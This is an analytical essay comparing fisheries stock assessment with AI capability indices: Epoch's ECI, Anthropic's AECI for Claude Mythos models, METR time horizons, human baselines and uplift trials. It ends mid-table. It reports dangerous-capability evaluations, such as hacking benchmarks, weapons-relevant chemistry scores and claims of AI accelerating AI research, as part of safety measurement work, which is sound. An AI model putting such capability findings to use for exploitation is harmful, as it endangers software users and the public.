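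Epoch produced some of the scores itself, using consistent tests. Others came from outside sources, which often gave different models different supporting software on the same benchmark. The outside scores therefore reflect both a model's ability and the quality of the elicitation, and the equation has no term to separate them.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation by least squares, without the error model that Epoch now uses. The equation fitted well where data were plentiful, explaining an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, compared with 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks was harder to estimate because few models did well on them, so most scores fell on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are.

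### Explaining capability by compute

Having estimated capability from scores alone, Ho and colleagues then related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

The term *b* stands for the quality of the training methods, which improves over time. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. The three estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.3 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

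A higher *k* means that compute explains more of AI progress and better methods explain less, much as a higher natural mortality means that fishing explains less of a cohort's decline. The value of *k* is poorly known. It was 0.20 for LLaMA 2, which implies that the compute requirement fell fourfold a year, and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which implies a twentyfold annual fall. Across all three generations, the plausible range was from no improvement to fiftyfold.

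The compute equation also has no effect on the capability estimates, because Ho and colleagues fitted it after making those estimates. Given the same few scores, a model would get the same estimate whether its developer used as much compute as for its predecessor or ten times as much. A stock assessment, by contrast, weighs a strange survey reading against what the population could plausibly have done.

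In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed a related approach called observational scaling laws. They took the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and reduced them to three capability numbers per model using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most. They assumed that each capability grows with the logarithm of training compute, at a rate specific to each model family, and that scores on a new task are a logistic function of the capabilities. When fitted to weaker models, this function predicted the scores of stronger ones better than compute or model size alone did.

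### Joining size, capability and scores in one model

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, comes closest to joining a process model to an observation model. Kearns objects that principal component analysis has no error term, so the effects of a benchmark's odd wording or faulty answer key end up in the capability estimates. Factor analysis, the usual tool in psychology, gives each test its own error term but ignores the size of the language model, so its main factor may be largely a proxy for size.

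Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has two layers:

capabilities = *w* × ln(number of parameters) + *ε*

adjusted scores = *L* × capabilities + *e*

A model's size is measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable values in it. The weights *w* describe how much each capability grows with size, and *L* describes how much each test draws on each capability. The adjustment straightens the logistic curve and allows for guessing. As in the state-space fish models, there are two kinds of error. The first, *ε*, is the difference between a model's capabilities and those predicted from its size, and the second, *e*, is the difference between its test scores and those predicted from its capabilities.

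Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 groups of reasoning puzzles. The data were unusually complete, with a score for every model on every group. With so many scores for each model, he could estimate five capabilities instead of one.

An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He presents this more even split as a benefit of his approach, but model size probably didn't cause it, because the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% when he adjusted the scores for the logistic curve and left size out. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but other conventional measures of fit got slightly worse.

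The prediction test is closer to what a safety evaluator needs. Kearns set aside one group of puzzles at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18 groups. He then used the weakest 80% of models to learn how scores on the set-aside group depend on capability, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20% on that group.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
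| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |

Both methods that use other test scores clearly beat size alone. The difference between the two methods is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from one group of puzzles about the order of events in time.

The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because many models on the leaderboard are close variants of one another. When Ilić and Gignac analysed an earlier version of the leaderboard, they cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove such near-duplicates. The statistical model also has no time variable. It describes how capability varies with size across a collection of AI models, and doesn't predict how capable the next generation will be when developers find a better way to train.

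### How Anthropic used the index on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Its safety policy has a capability threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. Whether AI is speeding up research became a pressing question in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic released it only to selected partners for cyber defence.

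Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which applies Epoch's approach to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The AECI counts each way of running a model, such as with or without written-out reasoning, as a separate model. Its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's because only a few benchmarks and models link the internal scores to the public ones.

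To measure acceleration, Anthropic kept the best version of each of its models and dropped those that did not set a new record. It split the remaining models at a chosen date, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it made the split. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that transcribes the figures, gives the underlying slopes:

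| Split at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |

A third split, at Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives a ratio of 2.0. Opus 4.6 was the last model to set a record before Mythos Preview, so the slope of 67.4 depends almost entirely on the estimate for one new model.

That estimate was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were at its level. To calculate error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. This range shows how much the estimate depends on individual benchmarks in the collection, but it probably understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on benchmarks in general. For a simple average, the spread across random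 80% subsets is half the standard error you would get by treating the benchmarks as a random sample from a larger pool. If the AECI behaves similarly, its error bars should be about twice as wide.

In a further check, Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. In another, it refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This could happen because the newest model always has the fewest suitable tests. Anthropic gives no figures for this second check.

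Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker, and the benchmarks Anthropic happens to track are themselves a selection. Anthropic also did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

The AECI can show a bend in the trend but not its cause. Unlike a fish assessment, which has separate terms for catches, natural deaths and recruits, the AECI trend contains only release dates, so Anthropic had to look elsewhere to decide whether AI had caused the speed-up. It concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, and gave four reasons:

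- Staff who worked on the advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, and also the hardest to back up in public.
- The bend reflects help from earlier models, because Mythos Preview could not have contributed to its own development in any large way. Its effect on later models was still unknown.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that the overall pace had less than doubled.
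- Several early claims that the model had made a major discovery by itself shrank when someone looked into them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later told Anthropic that it suspected the fourfold figure was too high.

### What the later system cards added

If AI had begun to speed up its own progress, each new model should have been further above the old trend than the last. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 was at 161.29 and Mythos Preview at 158.91, both a similar distance above the trend. It interpreted this as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put that model level with Mythos 5. By September, when it released figures for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was calling the jump "a one-time event".

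Each new card refits the whole index, which changes the estimates for older models too.

| Model | First estimate (95% interval) | September 2026 estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 (157.32–165.39) | 159.46 (156.30–165.46) |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.73 (157.35–167.11) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) | same |

Mythos 5's estimated score fell 1.8 points between June and September, as the number of benchmarks behind it grew from 67 to 97. That drop equals about six weeks of progress at the old pace of about 15.5 points a year. Anthropic correctly notes that such shifts are well within the error bars, but the error bars also limit what the index can rule out. In the September figures, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points above Mythos 5. At 67.4 points a year, the gap after three months would have been about 17 points, so the steepest slope from April clearly did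 not last. At 28.8 points a year, the gap would have been about 7 points, and the published intervals are too wide to rule that out with any confidence.

### Accounting identities and mere regularities

The number of fish in a cohort changes only through deaths and migration. This year's five-year-olds were last year's four-year-olds, even if scientists have the death rate wrong.

No such rule links one AI model to the next. A developer can release a new model that is less capable than its last one, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 after Mythos Preview. Compute and time predict capability fairly well, but the only reason to expect this to continue is that it has held so far. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They deliberately chose an unfavourable cutoff, just before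 the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using the full data, they found that progress had sped up in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale, but they could detect this only afterwards.

| Model | What predicts the hidden quantity | Fitted together with the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-at-age | Last year's numbers, minus deaths | Yes |
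| ECI | Nothing | No process model to fit |
| Compute equation of Ho and colleagues | Training compute and better methods | No, afterwards |
| Observational scaling laws | Training compute, for each model family | No, afterwards |
| Structured capabilities model of Kearns | Number of parameters | Yes |
| AECI trend | Release date | No, afterwards |

A finished model's abilities are fixed, which gives AI evaluation one identity of its own. The ECI already relies on this identity by giving each model a single capability value, whatever the date of the test. As a result, later data can improve old estimates, though less directly than in a fishery. When stronger models take a hard benchmark, their scores show how difficult it is, which changes the estimates for weaker models that took it earlier.

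Fitting a regularity can still be worthwhile when its errors are large, as with the recruitment curves that fisheries scientists use. An AI version could predict a new model's capability from its compute and release date, with a margin of error as large as past surprises, and then update the prediction using the model's test scores. This would help most when a model has few scores. Safety evaluators most need a good estimate when developers make a breakthrough, but the prediction would be least useful then.

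### One number or several

Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can capture a model's capabilities. They concede that this "is of course not the case", but defend the assumption because it is simple and works well. A good deal of evidence supports them, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. As Kearns reports, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in their benchmark results, and the first component in Ruan and colleagues' data accounted for about 80%. A sparse table also has too few scores to support more than one number per model. The average model has seven scores, so an analyst estimating three capabilities would have only two or three results for each.

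But the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places in images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the image benchmark. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which a second component, after general ability, separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest. Burnham called this component "Claudiness". If new benchmarks concentrate on coding, the models best at coding will rise on the index even if their other abilities don't improve, and this alone could produce some of the apparent acceleration.

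The number of points between two models on the ECI depends on the assumption that every benchmark has the same logistic shape. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but stretch the top of the scale, so that a straight trend would bend upwards. Nobody has shown that ten index points mean the same at 100 as at 160, whereas a tonne of mackerel is the same amount of fish in a large stock as in a small one.

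When assessing dangerous capabilities, an average can hide the ability that matters. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were statistically indistinguishable on the AECI in July 2026, so anyone who used the index to set safeguards would have treated them alike. Yet Anthropic found that Opus 5 was far behind at exploiting software flaws, which it had not been specifically trained to do. The models also differed in a test that gave them 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

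Kearns's two layers suggest a way to keep the index without relying on it for this purpose. Hacking ability, for example, could be a separate hidden quantity that depends partly on general capability and partly on its own error term. If a new model had no hacking tests, researchers would estimate its hacking ability from its general score, with an interval as wide as the differences in hacking ability between past models of similar general ability. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests this interval would be wide, but each hacking test would narrow it. To fit such a statistical model, researchers would need many AI models that had taken both general and hacking benchmarks.

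## What fixes the absolute scale

Points on a capability index have no meaning outside the index. A fish survey alone has a similar problem, but fisheries scientists can get around it because they know roughly how many fish boats have caught. AI evaluators have no equivalent figure, which is the most fundamental difference between the two problems.

### Counting fish by removing them

A survey's expected catch rate is *qN*, where *q* is catchability and *N* is the number of fish. A rate of 10 fish per haul could mean 500 fish with a *q* of 0.02, or 5,000 fish with a *q* of 0.002. More hauls would give a more precise estimate of *qN*, but could not determine *q* or *N* separately.

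Removing fish does separate them. Suppose the catch rate is 10, boats then take 100 fish, and the rate falls to 8:

10 = *qN*

8 = *q*(*N* − 100)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2 = 100*q*, so *q* is 0.02 and the stock was 500. Taking 100 fish cut the catch rate by a fifth, so 100 fish must have been a fifth of the stock.

With more readings, the analyst plots the catch rate against the total catch so far and fits a straight line. According to R Documentation's *depletion {FSA}*, a manual page for fisheries software, *q* is minus the slope of the line, and the initial stock is the intercept divided by *q*. Leslie and Davis published this method in a 1939 paper on counting rats.

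The method assumes that the population is closed, meaning that only the recorded catch changes it. It also assumes that *q* is constant and the same for every fish. In the table below, the true stock is always 500 fish and the boats always catch 100.

| What happened | Second catch rate | Estimated stock |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption held | 8 | 500 |
| The boats recorded only half their catch | 8 | 250 |
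| 50 fish swam in from elsewhere | 9 | 1,000 |
| Crews became 10% better at finding fish | 8.8 | 833 |

The catch must also be large enough to noticeably lower the catch rate. If the boats take only 10 of the 500 fish, the rate should fall from 10 to 9.8. A second reading that is 5% too low then gives an estimate of 145 fish. If the reading is 5% too high, the catch rate seems to have risen, and the formula gives minus 345 fish. When the boats take 100 fish, the same errors give estimates of 417 and 625 fish.

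Impossible answers like this occur in practice. *On the Potential Use of the Leslie Davis Depletion Model* (Rago, 2020) applies the method to 19 years of catches of *Illex* squid off the northeastern United States. These squid migrate, and the fishing season lasts almost as long as their lives, so the population is far from closed. The fit was acceptable in four years, marginal in two and unacceptable in the other 13. In seven of the 19 years, at least one measure of the catch rate gave a negative number of squid. For 2000, the estimate was 413 million using catch per trip and minus 2,730 million using catch per day at sea. A good fit doesn't prove much either. Rago, citing an older textbook, warns that migration and natural deaths can also produce a straight line.

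A catch-at-age model applies the same logic to many cohorts at once and allows for natural deaths. For any candidate population history, the best-fitting *q* is the geometric mean of the ratios between each survey reading and the number of fish available to the gear. Adjusting *q* can therefore compensate for any overall error in the estimated stock size, so only the catches constrain the absolute scale, and they do so poorly when fishing is light. If total mortality is 0.22 and natural mortality is 0.20, fishing mortality is 0.02. If natural mortality is instead 0.21, fishing mortality is half as high, and the same catch implies a stock about twice as large.

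Scientists have other ways to estimate *q*. They can measure the efficiency of one type of gear by fishing a small area with it repeatedly, or release a known number of tagged fish and see what share of the fish caught later have tags. All of these methods depend on knowing how many fish were removed or marked.

### Two free choices in the index

Testing a model uses up none of its ability, so no series of tests can do the job of the catch. In the ECI equation, the expected score depends only on the slope multiplied by the gap between capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues point out that two changes leave every expected score as it was:

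- **Shift:** add the same number to every capability and every difficulty.
- **Rescaling:** multiply every capability and difficulty by the same number, and divide every slope by it.

For example, a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. If we subtract 100 from the capability and the difficulty, divide both results by ten, and multiply the slope by ten, the model has a capability of 5 and WeirdML has a difficulty of 4.54 and a slope of 0.8. The expected score is still 59%.

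A fish survey has a fixed zero, because an empty sea gives empty nets, but the catch alone doesn't show how many fish in the sea each netted fish represents. The unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is also arbitrary, and the index has no fixed zero, because a score of 0% shows only that the test was too hard for the model.

Researchers settle both choices by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It fixes these two scores in every set of values its Bayesian program draws, so neither model has error bars, even though their abilities aren't known exactly. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to these two. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves and may change the anchors.

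A model that scores 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but we can't tell from that whether it can help someone make a weapon. Even the ratio of one half depends on the assumed logistic curve. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* notes that if each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would establish only the order of the models.

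Some thresholds can be applied without fixing the index's zero or unit. Anthropic's threshold for AI research compares two rates of progress, so shifting or rescaling the index doesn't affect it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI. The comparison still depends on the assumed curve. Most other capability thresholds concern whether a model can do a particular thing, so they require linking the index to something outside it.

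### Hours of human work

The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

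In 2025, Ho and colleagues connected their index to this measure. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an *R*² of 0.85), and the conversion, in minutes, was:

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to a time horizon of about three hours, reasonably close to METR's figure. Epoch AI says that five points on the current scale corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

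In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Sixteen hours is 2.8 doublings above GPT-5, or about 14 points, so no reliable data support this calibration above an ECI of about 164. Epoch AI found that the best score was rising by 14 points a year, so newer models would pass that limit about a year after GPT-5. METR has since extended its tests. In November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

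Hours are a real unit, unlike index points, but METR often has to estimate them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. As with an unknown *q* in a stock assessment, the trend is much more certain than the absolute level.

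An extra hour also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

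Time horizons are a proxy for danger. METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be graded automatically, whereas a real attack involves obstacles that the instructions don't cover. Models do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when METR judges the work as a whole. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

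### Putting people on the index

When Epoch launched the ECI, it had no human baseline, as a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledged. In 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* added one by entering groups of people in the benchmark table as if they were models. On the original scale, the results were:

| Group | Capability | When the best AI models passed it |
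|---|---|---|
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not by early 2026 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |

These figures are based on very little data, with only two to four scores for most groups, from studies with different time limits and incentives. The lab also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests that are easy for people and hard for models. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and experts had mostly taken hard science exams.

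The human baselines also match the time horizons poorly. Ho and colleagues' formula would give a domain expert a horizon of about two hours and an average person a horizon of about five seconds. They fitted the formula to AI models, which have a different mix of strengths from people, so there is little reason to expect it to work for people too.

The lab's sequel, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four, including one for scientific knowledge and one for long, multi-step "agentic" tasks. Only 6% of the table was filled in, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of axes, so the lab added two assumptions: that a more expert group is at least as good at everything, and that a new release in a family of models is usually better than the last. Even then, six of ten runs reached one solution and four reached another. In the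 first, the best models have only just reached the skilled generalist on agentic tasks, while in the second they will soon pass every group of people. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, much as three years of catches were consistent with a cohort that began with either 800 fish or 1,400.

The science results are the most relevant to danger. On one set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant chemistry, domain experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Every model since 2023 is above the human baselines on this axis, so if outscoring experts marked the threshold for danger, models passed it long ago. The lab says the result shows breadth of recall more than an ability to do science. Expert baselines therefore give the scale a familiar reference point, but they still measure exam performance.

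### Trials with novices

A controlled trial can measure something closer to harm, namely how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

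A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, which might be a fivefold increase.

The ratio has weaknesses as an absolute scale. If one novice in 50 succeeds unaided and five in 50 succeed with the model, *U* is 5, but one more success in the unaided group would halve it. If nobody succeeds unaided, *U* is infinite. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%, although the second would enable far more people to do harm. Vaccaro and colleagues think the ratio can also compare subjective quality scores, but these have no natural zero. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 doubles the score, but on a scale of 0 to 4 the same improvement is a rise from 1 to 3, which triples it. Reporting success rates for both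 groups would avoid most of these problems.

Trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting *U* for new models from a weighted sum of their benchmark scores, with weights learned from earlier trials. Developers would then run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This is the closest AI counterpart to measuring a gear's efficiency in an experiment and then relying on ordinary surveys. It remains a proposal, and the existing trials are a poor basis for it. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found inconsistent methods, missing control groups and samples that were too small. Fitting a separate weight for each benchmark would also require trials of more models than there are benchmarks.

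Trials still use safe stand-in tasks, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues would require results on the safe task to predict results on similar tasks, with an *R*² above, say, 0.25. That threshold is low, since it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

### Success at the real task

For AI research, evaluators can observe the outcome of concern directly, because AI companies already use their models to do it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably causing most of the increase. This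 goes against what Anthropic had said only weeks earlier, when it described the jump in its index as a one-time event. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The assessment comes closest to measuring a dangerous outcome directly, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also partly depends on the ECI, because a steeper slope on that index is part of the evidence for the doubling.

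Testers can check hacking ability in a similar way, by having a model attack real software, with permission, and seeing whether it breaks in. Repeating this with models that have different index scores would show how the chance of success rises with the score, at least for that kind of software and that level of elicitation. Testers can't do this for biological weapons, so the closest available calibration is a trial on a safe substitute.

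## What a fishing gear or a test cannot reach

A survey can find few old fish because few are left, or because old fish avoid the net. Similarly, an AI model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the testers didn't get it to do its best. The result looks the same either way, so choosing between the explanations requires evidence from outside the survey or test.

### Curves that stay flat and curves that fall

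A gear's selectivity for fish of a given age has two components (Crone, Maunder and colleagues, *Selectivity*, 2013). Contact selectivity is the chance that the gear catches a fish that meets it, and availability is the chance that the fish is in the area when the boats are there. Small fish that slip through the mesh have low contact selectivity, while old fish that have moved to deeper water are unavailable.

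Analysts give the age that the gear catches best a selectivity of 1. A flat-topped, or asymptotic, curve rises with age and then stays at 1. *Basics of Selectivity* gives the usual formula:

*s*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*k*(*a* − *a*₅₀)])

Here *a*₅₀ is the age at which selectivity reaches 50%, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *a*₅₀ is 4 and *k* is 1.5, selectivity is 18% at age three, 82% at age five and 95% at age six.

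A domed curve reaches 1 at some middle age and then falls, for example because the largest fish can outswim a trawl. Stock Synthesis users often choose a six-parameter formula that can produce either shape, which lets the data influence the shape. Crone and colleagues expect some doming in many fisheries, because fish don't mix evenly and boats fish some places harder than others. So even a gear that holds every large fish it meets can have a domed curve.

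### The same survey, twice as many old fish

Suppose a survey finds 60% as many eight-year-olds this year as it found seven-year-olds from the same cohort last year. If the gear catches both ages equally well, 40% of the cohort died, and total mortality, *Z*, is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. If the gear catches eight-year-olds only 80% as well as seven-year-olds, then 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the cohort survived, and *Z* is 0.29. If natural mortality, *M*, is 0.2, fishing mortality is 0.31 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

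The domed curve also implies many fish that the survey misses. Suppose every cohort started at the same size, and the survey finds 60% as many fish at each age as at the age before. With flat selectivity, for every 1,000 seven-year-olds there are 600 eight-year-olds, 360 nine-year-olds and so on, for a total of 1,500 older fish. If the gear instead catches each age only 80% as well as the one before, the true numbers are 750, 563 and so on, for a total of 3,000. Fisheries scientists call the weight of such unseen fish cryptic biomass.

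Another possible explanation is that old fish die faster from natural causes. With flat selectivity and an *M* of 0.42 at these ages, fishing mortality is again 0.09, but there are no hidden fish. A survey of this kind can't distinguish the three explanations.

Assessment teams commonly deal with this by assuming that at least one fishery or survey has a flat-topped curve. This assumption makes the estimates more stable and usually lower, which is cautious, but the model tends to fit the data less well. Crone and colleagues object that US rules already subtract a safety buffer meant for a neutral estimate from the catch limit. Without evidence for the flat curve, the assumption also makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

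*Influence of age-selective surveys on the reliability of stock* (1993) found, in simulations based on a Pacific rockfish, that biomass estimates were best when the survey's true curve was flat-topped, somewhat worse when it was domed, and worst when the survey caught mainly young fish. Reviewers of NOAA's 2019 assessment of white hake concluded that strong doming can make a survey's age data almost useless. Teams can also average several models instead of choosing one curve shape. For cod in the Bering Sea, NOAA Fisheries took a weighted average of seven models, only some of which allowed a domed survey curve.

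### The dispute over Gulf of Maine cod

In 2003, the New England fishery council declared Gulf of Maine cod overfished and cut the number of days boats could spend at sea. The limit was 50% of the spawning stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and a virtual population analysis had put the 2001 stock at 27%. But a statistical catch-at-age assessment done at the time put it above 100%.

Butterworth and Rademeyer, in *Statistical Catch-at-Age analysis vs ADAPT-VPA*, traced most of the difference to selectivity. The virtual population analysis had forced the selectivity curve to be flat-topped. Their own model estimated the curve instead. By its estimates, research surveys caught cod aged seven or older 72% as well as six-year-olds, and commercial boats caught them 52% as well. When they forced both curves to be flat, the negative log-likelihood rose by 35 units, far above the usual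 cutoff of 1.92. They call such comparisons illustrative, since the likelihood total includes penalties and treats some related data as independent. But the misfit was systematic, because nearly all the samples contained fewer old fish than the flat curve predicted.

When they let the virtual population analysis estimate its own selectivity curve, it also produced a dome-shaped curve and a larger stock. Whether the stock was below the limit also depended on the assumption about recruitment. The analysis put the stock below the limit only with flat selectivity and Beverton–Holt recruitment. With a Ricker curve, in which recruitment falls when the spawning stock is very large, the stock was above the limit even if selectivity was flat.

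Some of the missing old cod may have died. When Butterworth and Rademeyer raised natural mortality, *M*, from 0.2 to 0.3, the model fitted slightly better and the dome shrank. Surveys were then estimated to catch the oldest cod 89% as well as six-year-olds, with a 95% interval of 82% to 97% that still excluded a flat curve. Their later update, Butterworth and Rademeyer (2023), also fitted better with the higher *M*. Butterworth and Rademeyer wanted independent evidence that old cod avoid trawls or leave the area, which refitting the same age data cannot provide. Fishing-industry groups paid for the original study, which supported the larger estimate.

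Lake Michigan whitefish are a second example. In *Evaluating the Performance and Applicability of State-Space Stock Assessment Models*, Liljestrand (2023) built a new model that estimated a domed curve where the existing model had a flat-topped one. The new model estimated more fish and lower mortality, but it also differed in other ways, so the dome may explain only part of the change.

### Where a benchmark can separate models

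The ECI links capability to benchmark scores with the same formula as a flat-topped selectivity curve. The flat top makes a survey reliable for old fish, but it makes a benchmark useless for telling strong models apart, because they all score near the maximum. A benchmark's precision is dome-shaped, highest for models whose capability matches the benchmark's difficulty and lower for weaker or stronger ones.

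The peak follows from two formulas. When capability rises by one point, the expected score *μ* rises by about *αμ*(1 − *μ*), where *α* is the slope. Dividing Epoch AI's noise term, 2*σ*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), by this rise gives the error in a capability estimate based on one score:

error = 2*σ* / [*α*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*))]

For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a *σ* of 0.1, the errors are roughly:

| Capability above the benchmark's difficulty | Expected score | Error in index points |
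|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 22 | 90% | 7 |
| 46 | 99% | 20 |

The errors are the same for models equally far below the benchmark's difficulty.

Most benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, and so were nearly all the company's existing hacking tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Anthropic ran 35 challenges ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved every one every time. Harder tests still separated the models, some much better than others, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5:

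| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: find a flaw that crashes a program | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench: steps completed towards an attack on Chrome's code engine | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox 147: turn a crash into a working attack | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 looks almost as good as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but succeeds only a tenth as often on the Firefox test. The Firefox test would have been little help in comparing earlier models, though, because Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts.

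### One set of weights, two levels of performance

Safeguards can hide an ability even when a test is at the right level. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and sells Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. In Anthropic's apps, those requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

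| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
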